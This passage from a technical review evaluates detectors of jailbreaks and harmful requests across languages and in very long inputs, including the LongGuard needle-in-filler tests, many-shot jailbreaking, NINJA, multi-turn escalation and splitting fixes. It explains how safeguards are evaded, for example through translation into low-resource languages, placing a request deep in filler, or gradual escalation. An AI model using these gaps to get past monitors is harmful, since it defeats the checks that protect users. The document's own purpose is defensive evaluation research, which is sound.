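| The same story in Arabic | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Missed |

Translation lowers the score of the reworded attack by 0.12, but the detector still catches it. The detector misses the story in both languages because nothing in the codebook resembles it. If other harmless prompts scored as high as 0.79, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 0.80, and the detector would then miss the Arabic copy of attack A too.

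Alanova and colleagues translated four English test collections into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using Google Translate and an open translation model, M2M100. The next table gives recall at a false positive rate of about 1%. The ranges span the results from the two translation programs.

| Collection | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 82.9–85.3% | 80.1–87.7% | 78.5–82.3% |
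| Prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 22.2% | 21.6–22.8% | 20.1–21.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–18.0% | 17.0–21.0% | 17.0–21.0% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.2–5.8% | 4.5–5.3% | 6.1–6.4% |

Recall varies far more between collections than between languages. Safe-guard-prompt-injection consists mostly of attacks that follow familiar templates, and these stay close to the codebook after translation. AEGIS 2.0 covers many kinds of unsafe text, and the detector misses almost all of it even in English. The codebook comes from a separate training portion of Prompt-injection-safety, but recall on that collection is only about a quarter because many of its harmless prompts also score high.

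The paper reports AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.88 for the translated Safe-guard prompts in one table, but 0.98 to 0.99 in another. The higher values fit the paper's other results better. At one threshold, the detector caught 93.1% of the Russian attacks with a false positive rate of 4.6%, which requires an AUROC of at least 0.89.

The threshold needed for a 1% false positive rate also differs between languages. On AEGIS 2.0 it was about 0.80 in English and 0.73 in Arabic, so harmless Arabic prompts score lower and an English threshold would be higher than necessary for Arabic. The threshold varies even more between collections, and in English it was only 0.68 on Safe-guard. Alanova and colleagues propose a single threshold of 0.66 to keep false alarms near 1%. But on Prompt-injection-safety, a threshold of 0.725 flagged 28.4% of the harmless English prompts, so 0.66 would flag at least as many.

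For the same reason, the paper's most favourable result should be treated with caution. The team put the filter in front of three language models and reported 96.2% fewer successful jailbreaks on Prompt-injection-safety and 18.6% fewer on AEGIS 2.0. In one of the Russian tests behind the higher figure, the counts imply that only 8 of 500 unsafe prompts got past the filter. A filter with 22% recall would have let through about 390, so the threshold must have been much lower in this experiment and the false positive rate much higher.

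The choice of encoder can matter more on translated prompts than on English ones. On Prompt-injection-safety, the encoders BGE-M3 and multilingual-e5-large had almost the same recall in English (25.6% and 24.4%). On M2M100's Chinese translations, recall was 21.6% with BGE-M3 and 4.8% with multilingual-e5-large.

### Training an encoder to ignore the language

The codebook detector uses an existing general-purpose encoder. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead trained an encoder to give jailbreaks in different languages similar representations. Their detector, MLJailDe, is a small classifier built on the text encoder DeBERTa and takes only the prompt as input.

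The team started with 540 English prompts, half of them jailbreaks. A language model translated each prompt three times into each of ten languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Burmese and Swahili, then translated each version back into English. The team scored each back-translation from 1 to 5 for accuracy and discarded those below 4.

In a second check, a translated harmless prompt had to produce much the same answer as the original, and a translated jailbreak still had to get a harmful answer from a model. The best translation that passed went into the training set, and if none passed, the prompt was left out for that language. These checks should remove mistranslations like those in MultiJail. They left 2,232 harmless prompts but only 1,239 jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks stopped working in translation.

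Training combined ordinary classification, with extra weight on the scarcer jailbreaks, and a contrastive objective, which rewards the encoder for placing examples with the same label close together. The contrastive loss is:

L = − Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) × Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / T) ]

For each prompt i in a training batch, zᵢ is a vector of 128 numbers derived from the encoder's output and scaled to length 1. P(i) is the set of other prompts in the batch with the same label, p runs over that set, and j runs over every prompt in the batch except i. The fraction is large when prompt i is more similar to p than to the rest of the batch, so training reduces the loss by moving jailbreaks closer together and harmless prompts away from them. With the constant T set to 0.1, raising a similarity by only 0.1 multiplies its exponential term by about 2.7.

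The formula has no term for language or for what a prompt asks, so it draws a Bengali jailbreak towards every other jailbreak in the batch, including Swahili ones on unrelated subjects. The encoder therefore learns to separate jailbreaks from other prompts rather than to match prompts with the same meaning. When Jiang and colleagues drew together only translations of the same prompt, the detector caught every jailbreak but raised many more false alarms.

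The test set contained 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts, each in English and the ten other languages. The table compares MLJailDe with some of its 14 baselines and with versions trained on less data.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe | 99.7 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5, instructed to act as judge | 91.6 | 99.7 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as judge | 85.5 | 100.0 | 92.2 |
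| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 95.1 | 52.7 | 67.8 |
| JBShield (reads activations) | 45.2 | 57.6 | 50.7 |
| Plain DeBERTa classifier, English training data | 96.9 | 47.3 | 63.5 |
| Plain DeBERTa classifier, filtered multilingual data | 96.7 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| MLJailDe, English training data | 97.2 | 10.6 | 19.1 |
| MLJailDe, unfiltered translations | 95.0 | 98.5 | 96.7 |

The version of MLJailDe trained only in English directly tests the hypothesis, and it did badly, catching only 35 of the 330 jailbreaks (10.6% recall). Thirty of the 330 are in English, so if the detector caught all of those, it caught about 5 of the 300 in other languages. The plain classifier, trained on the same English prompts, caught almost half of all the jailbreaks. With only one language to learn from, the contrastive objective may have made the encoder rely more heavily on English wording. The encoder is also not the multilingual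 version of DeBERTa, which reached an F1 of 99.5 with the full training set. The team did not report how well that version transfers from English alone.

Most of MLJailDe's advantage comes from having translated training data at all. Filtering the translations raised F1 from 96.7 to 98.5, but repeated runs of the complete method ranged from 96.6 to 98.5, with a mean of 97.3. Neither the gain from filtering nor the gain over the plain classifier trained on the filtered data is larger than this variation between runs.

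Jiang and colleagues tested unseen languages by removing one language at a time from training. F1 on the removed language averaged 97.1. It was lowest for Burmese, at 87.7, where the detector caught 25 of 30 jailbreaks and raised two false alarms. With so few prompts, the true recall in Burmese could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. When the team removed six languages at once, F1 stayed above 95.

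Seven of the ten languages come from South Asia, so removing Gujarati, for example, still left related languages such as Marathi in training. None of the other languages is closely related to Burmese or shares its script, which may explain why Burmese scored lower. The team did not run any baseline with the same languages removed, so the results show that MLJailDe can transfer to a new language, but not that it transfers better than a plain classifier.

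### Reading activations across languages

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, looked for a shared representation in the protected model's own activations. They first searched for the layer where translations are most alike, then trained a classifier on that layer. They measured the similarity with a quantity they call the U-Score:

U-Score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

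Each pair has an English sentence and a sentence in another language, and similarity is again the cosine similarity between their averaged token activations. Subtracting the similarity of unrelated pairs matters because a layer could give every sentence nearly the same activations. Translations would then be very similar, but so would unrelated sentences, so the U-Score would be near zero.

In Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, the U-Score peaked at layer 57 of 81. On four toxicity tests, a classifier reading that layer averaged 73.4% accuracy, compared with 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether a classifier works in other languages, even with the same training data.

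Verma and colleagues translated 2,800 labelled English prompts into 52 natural languages and 20 ciphers, such as Base64, which made 73 "languages" with English. They trained OMNIGuard's classifier, a small neural network, on about half of these and tested it on the rest. They also further trained the guard models PolyGuard and DuoGuard on the same half. In the unseen languages, OMNIGuard averaged 81.9% accuracy, PolyGuard 75.1% and DuoGuard 37.1%.

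Five of the seven test sets behind those averages contain almost no harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged almost nothing scored close to 0% on them. It scored about 50% on the other two, which mix toxic and harmless text. Accuracy on the five is effectively recall, and there OMNIGuard averaged 85.8% in unseen languages, compared with 75.9% for PolyGuard. On the two mixed sets, PolyGuard was slightly ahead, with 74.1% to 72.8% on one and 72.3% to 71.4% on the other.

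The same pattern appears when the comparison isn't limited to unseen languages. The original PolyGuard was between 1 and 3 points more accurate than OMNIGuard on all four mixed collections, which include Thai tweets and Ukrainian posts. OMNIGuard may flag more prompts overall rather than better separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Setting both detectors to the same false positive rate would show whether this is so. The mixed collections also test toxicity rather than requests for harmful help, so the type of text could account for some of the difference.

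The unseen languages were not entirely new to OMNIGuard either. Verma and colleagues chose which layer's activations it reads by using ordinary sentences in all 73 languages, including those left out of classifier training. This probably gave only a small advantage, because the sentences had no safety labels and the choice depended on an average over all the languages. Model size may matter more, since OMNIGuard reads the activations of a model with 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as PolyGuard has.

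A probe also cannot use understanding that the protected model lacks. OMNIGuard averaged 86.2% accuracy in natural languages and 73.1% in ciphers, and tended to do better in languages where Llama could tell positive from negative film reviews. Verma and colleagues see some protection in this, since a model that barely understands a language is also harder to attack in it. But a model might understand enough of a request to answer it while its activations still differ from those the probe learned.

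Detectors that read activations don't always carry over between languages. JBShield looks for activation patterns linked to toxic content and to jailbreaking, and flags a prompt if both are present. Judging by its precision and recall in the MLJailDe tests, it flagged about 70% of the harmless prompts and only 58% of the jailbreaks.

### The refusal direction in different languages

Some detectors read the refusal direction, which is computed from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether this direction is the same in every language. They computed it from English prompts and removed it from the model's activations while the model processed harmful prompts in other languages, then did the same with directions from German, Chinese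 and Thai. In each case, the model's compliance rate was close to or above 90% in nearly every language tested.

This shows that refusal in one language depends on much the same direction as refusal in another. For a detector to work in a language, harmful prompts in that language must also lie further along the direction than harmless ones. If harmful prompts in Tajik barely move the activations along the refusal direction, the model will answer them and the detector will pass them, even though refusal in Tajik still depends on that direction. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated in languages other than English.

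Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured both properties in three more languages on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any change to the activations, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance to at least 97.7% in all four languages.

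The raw rise in Tajik was only about 7 points, because the model had so few refusals left to lose. Ivanova therefore divided each rise by the largest rise possible:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction in Tajik, this gives (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920), or about 0.89, so removing that direction eliminated most of the remaining refusals. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik were much weaker. Removing the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model comply less in Bashkir.

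Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with little refusal do not reliably change behaviour in any language. That is somewhat too strong, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. Still, a developer should not expect to build a good refusal detector from prompts in a language where the model seldom refuses.

Ivanova measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means harmful and harmless prompts form distinct groups, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

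| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

The separation nearly disappears in the languages where the model refuses least, so a detector that reads this layer would probably do worse there. The scores don't show how much worse, because a silhouette score uses every number in the activations, while a trained probe can ignore most of them and may still find a useful boundary. Poor translations could also blur the groups, and Ivanova was least confident checking the Bashkir ones.

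The choice of layer also matters here. All five scores come from layer 30, where the English direction worked best. The Bashkir direction most resembled the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so around layers 20 to 25. A probe that reads several layers might recover some of the lost signal, but Ivanova did not test one.

None of these experiments tests a separate harmfulness direction across languages. OMNIGuard comes closest because its classifier learns from labels for harmful content rather than from the model's refusals. Its high recall suggests that a model can represent a request as harmful in many languages, perhaps including some in which it doesn't refuse. To test that, researchers would need to use the same prompts in the same model to measure whether it refuses, its refusal direction and its harmfulness direction.

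### Evidence for unseen languages

OMNIGuard has the best evidence for catching harmful prompts in languages missing from its labelled training data. Its developers tested it in far more languages than the other teams did and compared it with guard models trained on the same languages. However, it shows no advantage over PolyGuard on false alarms. An operator without access to the protected model's activations could use MLJailDe, whose results on languages removed from its training data are promising but rest on 30 jailbreaks per language. The codebook needs no training and can catch translated copies of known attacks, but it misses too many other attacks to be the only detector.

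No study has compared these three detectors on the same prompts with the false positive rate held equal in each language. OMNIGuard's multilingual tests don't include a version trained only on English, so they can't show whether reading activations removes the need for translated training data. A fair comparison of reading activations with reading text would use the same underlying model and the same labelled examples for the probe and the guard model. It would also need harmless prompts with alarming words, written by native speakers, because translated attacks can't show how often a detector would block ordinary users.

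## Why do detectors miss harmful requests inside very long inputs?

Most guard models were trained to classify texts of a few sentences or paragraphs. People now give language models whole documents, code repositories and long conversations too, and a harmful request can be anywhere inside them. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 open guard models on such inputs. On average, the guards caught 73% of the unsafe texts when inputs were 256 words long and 23% when they were 32,768 words long.

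### Needles and filler

Chen and colleagues took short texts with known labels, which they call needles, and surrounded each one with neutral filler. The needles came from 17 public safety test sets and included safe and unsafe examples of both prompts and model answers.

The filler came from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, which the team cut into pieces of up to 2,048 characters. Several guards checked each piece, once as a prompt and once as an answer, and the team discarded any piece that a guard flagged in either role. Otherwise, a guard might flag the filler and appear to have found the needle.

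The inputs came in eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. The needle sat at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. Half of the inputs used randomly chosen filler, and the other half used filler on a topic close to the needle's. There were 30,400 inputs in total, of which 17,600 contained an unsafe needle. Each input's correct label was that of its needle.

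### Recall at each length

The table gives results for 10 of the 15 configurations tested. There are more configurations than models because two versions of Qwen3Guard each ran in strict and loose modes. All figures are percentages.

| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 | Unreadable outputs, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
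| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 | 39.7 |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 92.1 | 85.0 | 7.4 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 8B | 78.0 | 69.1 | 36.9 | 14.1 | 16.9 | 86.3 | 54.1 | 36.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 0.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
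| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 84.8 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | 56.5 | 44.5 | 39.3 | 31.1 | 10.3 | 96.4 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 | 6.5 |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 6.0 |

Mean unsafe recall fell by 50.1 points between the shortest and longest inputs, while mean safe recall rose by 1.3. (The paper's text reports a fall in safe recall, but the figures in its table average to a rise.) Results varied widely between detectors. ShieldGemma labelled every input of 16,384 words or more as safe, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's unsafe recall fell by only 15 points over the whole range. PolyGuard still caught 87% of unsafe inputs at 4,096 words, though it also flagged a third of the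 safe inputs at 256 words.

Mean recall never rises as inputs get longer, but recall for some models does, so the monotonic fall that Chen and colleagues describe does not hold for every model. Recall for Nemotron Guard V2 was higher at 32,768 words than at 4,096, and recall for both Nemotron Guard V3 and Llama Guard 4 rose slightly between the last two lengths in the table.

Some of the errors are formatting failures rather than wrong judgements. A guard has to give its verdict in a fixed format, and on very long inputs some guards produced text that the scoring program couldn't read. The team counted each unreadable output as an error, whether the needle was labelled safe or unsafe. WildGuard's figures imply that at least 37% of its misses at 32,768 words were unreadable outputs. An operator could catch those unsafe inputs by treating unreadable outputs as flags, but WildGuard would then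 still flag 43% of the safe inputs.

Safe recall rose in 11 configurations and fell in the other four, which were also the only ones to produce more than 1% unreadable outputs. Most guards are therefore more likely to label an input "safe" when it is long, whether or not it is harmful.

The position of the needle also matters. For unsafe prompts, recall was higher when the needle was at either end than when it was further inside, by 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at 16,384 words. Needles at the very end lost much of this advantage at the longest length, where recall fell from 55.5% to 31.3%. For unsafe answers, guards did best when the needle came first. An attacker who can choose the position is therefore more likely to succeed than the averages suggest.

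### Needle share and length

A longer input has more words, and the needle makes up a smaller part of them. Chen and colleagues define the needle share as:

s = number of words in the needle / number of words in the input

A 100-word needle makes up 39% of a 256-word input but only 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. When the needle took up at least half of the input, the guards caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe answers. When it took up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. These figures can't separate the effect of the needle's share from that of the input's length, because the smallest shares occur in the longest inputs.

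To separate the effect of an input's length from the effect of its share of harmful text, the team built 8,800 control inputs. Each repeats a harmful request until it fills the required length, so the inputs vary in length but consist entirely of harmful text.

| Input | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle in neutral filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
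| Needle repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

These averages include Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones. Recall dropped only a third as much with repeated needles, which suggests that length didn't cause the whole fall. If the two effects add, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 points, and the change from harmful text to filler accounts for the other 33.

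That division is approximate. Repetition gives a guard many chances to recognize the harmful text, so the control may understate how much length hurts detection when the harmful text appears only once. But a paragraph repeated 300 times is unlike anything in a guard's training data, which could itself cause errors.

The remaining 18-point fall means that a guard can fail on a long input even when all of it is harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest that some inputs exceed the length a model can accept, or reach token positions that were rare in its training. For example, WildGuard's base model, Mistral 7B, accepts about 32,000 tokens, and 32,768 English words usually need more than that. But this limit can't explain most of WildGuard's misses, since its recall had already fallen to 13.7% at 4,096 words.

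General language models also get worse as inputs grow. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave models deliberately simple tasks, including copying out a series of repeated words, and found that performance fell as the inputs got longer. Their employer, Chroma, makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

Many-shot jailbreaking, a known attack, gives further evidence of a length effect. The attacker fills a prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, then adds one more question. Harmful material makes up most of the prompt, yet mean recall across six guards fell from 93.3% at about 4,000 words to 39.4% at about 64,000. Some of these errors were again unreadable outputs. YuFeng-XGuard, for instance, produced them for 88% of the prompts, apparently because it continued the pattern of the examples. However, as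 one of six guards, it can account for at most 17 points of the 54-point fall.

### How filler draws attention away from the needle

A language model combines information from different tokens through attention. At each token, the model scores every earlier token for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ)

Softmax gives each token a weight, and the model then takes a weighted average of the information held at those tokens. A guard gives its verdict after the last token of its input, so harmful text can affect the verdict only if its information reaches that token.

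In a simple case, every filler token has the same score and every needle token scores higher by an amount a. For a needle of m tokens in an input of n tokens, the needle's part of the attention is:

A = m × exp(a) / (m × exp(a) + n − m)

Suppose the needle has 50 tokens and an advantage of 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.4, the needle tokens together count as much as 369 filler tokens. An input of 250 tokens has 200 filler tokens, so the needle receives 369 / (369 + 200), or about 65% of the attention. An input of 32,000 tokens has 31,950 filler tokens, and the same needle receives only about 1%, because each added filler token takes a small amount of attention. To keep 65%, the needle's advantage would have to rise from 2 to about 7.1.

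A real model has many attention heads in each layer, each with its own scores, and filler tokens don't all score alike. Chen and colleagues measured the attention from the last token in six guards, averaged over all heads and layers. From the shortest to the longest inputs, attention to the needle dropped by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, compared with a factor of 57 in the example. One possible reason is that some heads give the needle a much larger score advantage than in the example. With an advantage of 6, the needle in the example would receive 99% of the attention in the short input and 39% in the long one, a drop by a factor of only 2.6.

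Attention shifted from the needle to the filler, while attention to the guard's own instructions and formatting markers changed much less. When the needle filled the whole input, attention to it was slightly higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

The next step is the verdict itself. The team compared the guard's logits, or raw scores, for the two verdicts:

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

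The guard answers "unsafe" if the margin is above zero. On unsafe inputs with filler, the mean margin shrank in all six guards as length increased, and in several guards the margins of many inputs fell below zero. For example, a prompt with a margin of 3 in a short input might have a margin of −1 in a long one, which would change the verdict to "safe". With repeated needles, the margins did not consistently fall.

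The team measured margins only on unsafe inputs. Margins on safe inputs may have fallen too, because most guards also labelled more of those inputs correctly. If both fell by similar amounts, a lower threshold for long inputs would catch many of the harmful requests the guards missed. Comparing AUROC at each length would test this.

### Does the loss of attention cause the misses?

Part of the evidence is a set of correlations across 48 points, one for each combination of six guards and eight lengths. Each point has an average attention to the needle, an average margin and a recall. All three fall as inputs get longer, so they would be correlated even if none affected the others. The team therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each relationship that length can explain.

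| Pair of measurements | Correlation | Partial correlation, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Attention, margin and recall are still correlated after this correction, as expected if attention affects the margin and the margin affects recall. Chen and colleagues note that this doesn't establish strict causality, because some unmeasured factor could affect all three. There are other reasons for caution. Each guard supplies eight of the points, so lasting differences between the guards could produce much of the correlation. The link between margin and recall is also nearly automatic, because the sign of the margin determines the verdict.

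Stronger evidence comes from interventions, including one that stopped the guards from attending to the filler in unsafe inputs of 8,192 words or more. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the guards could attend to an equal amount of random filler instead of the harmful text, recall was 24.0%, so shortening the input without keeping the harmful text in view does not explain the gain. The experiment shows that filler causes misses, but it can't show that filler does so by drawing attention away from the harmful text, because hiding the filler also removes any other effect it might have.

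A second experiment changed attention directly. The top 5% of heads account for between 28% and 52% of the attention to the needle. The team selected the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured needle tokens over filler tokens at every length. They then multiplied the attention these heads paid to the needle and rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

| Attention to the needle in the selected heads | Change in recall |
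|---|---|
| Multiplied by 2 | +1.5 points |
| Multiplied by 4 | +3.8 points |
| Multiplied by 8 | +6.4 points |

The same change to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This is good evidence that attention in the selected heads affects the verdict. The largest gain from changing them is less than a third of the 22-point gain from hiding the filler, though the experiment changed only 5% of the heads. A more direct test would be to reduce attention to the needle in a short input. If that produced the same misses, it would show that the loss of attention is enough to cause them.

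These heads mostly exist before guard training. Much the same heads attend to the needle in each guard's base model, but at 32,768 words the top 5% of heads carry a share 8 to 20 points smaller than in the guard. Training on safety labels seems to strengthen heads that the model already uses to find relevant text, and one repair works by further sharpening attention in these heads.

### Does it matter what the filler is?

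Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 800 needles in real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia text. Recall fell with each kind of filler.

| Filler | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% | −41.3 points |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% | −34.7 points |
| Chinese | 71.7% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 38.7% | −33.0 points |

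Each recall figure is based on only 50 unsafe needles, judged by six guards, so small differences between rows mean little. But recall falls substantially in all three rows as inputs get longer, so English encyclopedia text is unlikely to be the cause.

The kind of filler makes some difference. At 256 words, the guards caught the same needles 15 percentage points more often in code than in conversation, although the needles made up the same share of the input in both. Perhaps a harmful request stands out more in code, or ordinary conversation makes an input look safer.

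There is evidence that detectors can treat harmless text as a sign that an input is safe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's prompt. It compared five detectors' verdicts on 6,795 harmful prompts with and without five Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from correct to wrong.

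One passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and using ten added few more. A 15-word question makes up roughly 8% of the input with one 170-word passage and less than 1% with ten, so if needle share were the only factor, recall should have kept falling. The exception was Llama Guard 4, for which harmful changes rose from 55% of all changes with one passage to 95% with ten.

She and colleagues suggest that guards have a "benign-context bias", in which any informative, harmless text pushes the verdict towards "safe" because guards associate such text with safe content. In support of this, the same treatment changed about 14% of verdicts on harmless prompts that look alarming, and two thirds of those changes were corrections. But attention dilution would also produce these corrections, because the alarming words receive less attention too. The control with repeated needles can't separate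 the two explanations, since it removes both the dilution and the reassuring text. Both effects probably contribute, with the bias appearing after the first few hundred words and dilution continuing to grow as the input gets longer.

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) separately varied the length of the input and the proportion of it that was harmful. They gave three general language models numbered lists of social media posts and comments, 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. At a given length, Llama 3 found a larger fraction of the harmful sentences when they made up more of the list. When their proportion was held constant, this fraction fell as the list grew. That drop can't be attributed to length alone, because each harmful sentence also became a smaller part of the input.

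The results also suggest that recall drops partly because the model flags fewer sentences overall. When Llama 3 judged sentences one at a time, it caught 98.4% of the toxic ones in one collection, but only 28.4% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. When it judged many sentences at once, the number it flagged was closer to the true number of toxic sentences, but it often flagged the wrong ones.

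### Probes and larger models

Averaging probes have a simpler form of the same weakness. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on cyber-attack requests attached to so much code that the inputs were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The table also includes results for three Gemini models instructed to act as judges, and for conversations that begin innocently and become openly malicious.

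| Detector | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, very long | False alarms, very long | Missed attacks, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% |

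An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, using the same softmax function as the model. This helps on short inputs, but less on very long ones. Among 900,000 tokens, a 50-token request whose softmax scores were 2 higher than the rest would receive only about 0.04% of the weight. The probe missed nearly nine in ten long attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless inputs, as expected if harmless tokens dominate its weighted average.

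The two larger Gemini models missed no more attacks in very long inputs than in short ones. So a language model can find a harmful request in a very long text, though few guards of 7 to 12 billion parameters do so reliably. The requests came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last code repository. This made the test easier in one respect, because the guard tests by Chen and colleagues found that harmful requests deep inside the input were the hardest to find. The short and long sets also used different requests, so the small improvements in longer inputs may not be an effect of length.

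### Real conversations and reasoning

Inserted needles closely resemble one real threat, a harmful passage hidden in an otherwise harmless document. A published attack called NINJA places a harmful request inside harmless text written by a language model. On 960 such prompts, averaging about 4,600 words, the six guards that Chen and colleagues studied most closely caught 65% on average. Nemotron Guard V2 caught 35% and Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 93%.

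A harmful conversation may have no single needle to find, in which case needle share has no clear meaning. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who start with innocent questions and escalate gradually, or return later to a topic that the model refused to discuss. Each message may look harmless on its own, with the intent appearing only in how the messages relate. A detector that found the most suspicious message and read it in isolation could still miss the attack.

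Kramár and colleagues found that conversations in which an attacker escalates make detectors less accurate, separately from the effect of length. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on very long inputs than on short prompts, but it missed more attacks in these conversations. The conversations were synthetic, so real attackers might escalate in other ways.

Hu and colleagues built a detector that first summarizes each message, then relates the summaries to one another while keeping access to the individual tokens. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks in a test of 14,038 conversations. Its F1 was 0.94, compared with about 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. Detection became significantly worse when the team used a simple average in place of the part that relates messages.

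The detector reads at most the first 256 tokens of each message and the latest 24 messages, or 6,144 tokens in all. Its results therefore can't show what happens over tens of thousands of words. The limit can also cause a miss more simply than dilution does, because the detector never reads a request placed at the end of a long message.

Long outputs pose a related problem. Some models write out a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, tested six moderation tools on 800 answers and 800 traces that three experts had labeled. They report each tool's scores separately for three of the models that wrote these texts. F1 was lower on traces than on answers in all 18 comparisons, by 0.2 to 35.2 points. WildGuard, for example, scored 67.3 on Grok 3's answers and 53.4 on its traces.

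This fits with dilution, since a harmful step can be a small part of a long trace. But traces also contain false starts and contradictions, and many end with a safe conclusion that may mislead a guard. They also aren't extremely long, averaging about 810 words in the test set that Li and colleagues later built. Chen and colleagues lengthened these traces by surrounding them with Wikipedia text, so their test of long reasoning also tests whether guards can find harmful content inserted into other text. A better test would start from naturally long traces and remove harmless steps while keeping the harmful step and the conclusion. If guards then caught more of the traces, length or dilution would be the likely cause of the earlier misses.

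## What restores detection in long inputs, and at what cost?

A harmful request in a long input makes up little of the text and receives little of the guard model's attention. One fix is to give the guard shorter texts, and another is to increase its attention to the tokens that already receive the most. Chen and colleagues tested both on six open guard models without retraining them.

### Splitting the input

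The splitting method works as follows:

1. Cut the input into pieces of W words, where W is 64, 128, 256 or 512.
2. Give each piece to the guard separately.
3. Flag the whole input if the guard flags any piece.

When a long input is split into pieces, a short request makes up far more of one piece than of the whole input. But if a boundary falls within the request, each piece contains only part of it. The multilingual guard described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses overlapping pieces to avoid this. With pieces of 1,024 tokens that start every 512 tokens, any passage of up to 512 tokens lies entirely within at least one piece. For an input of 32,000 tokens, the overlap increases the number of pieces from 32 to 62, which roughly doubles the computation.

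### Sharpening attention

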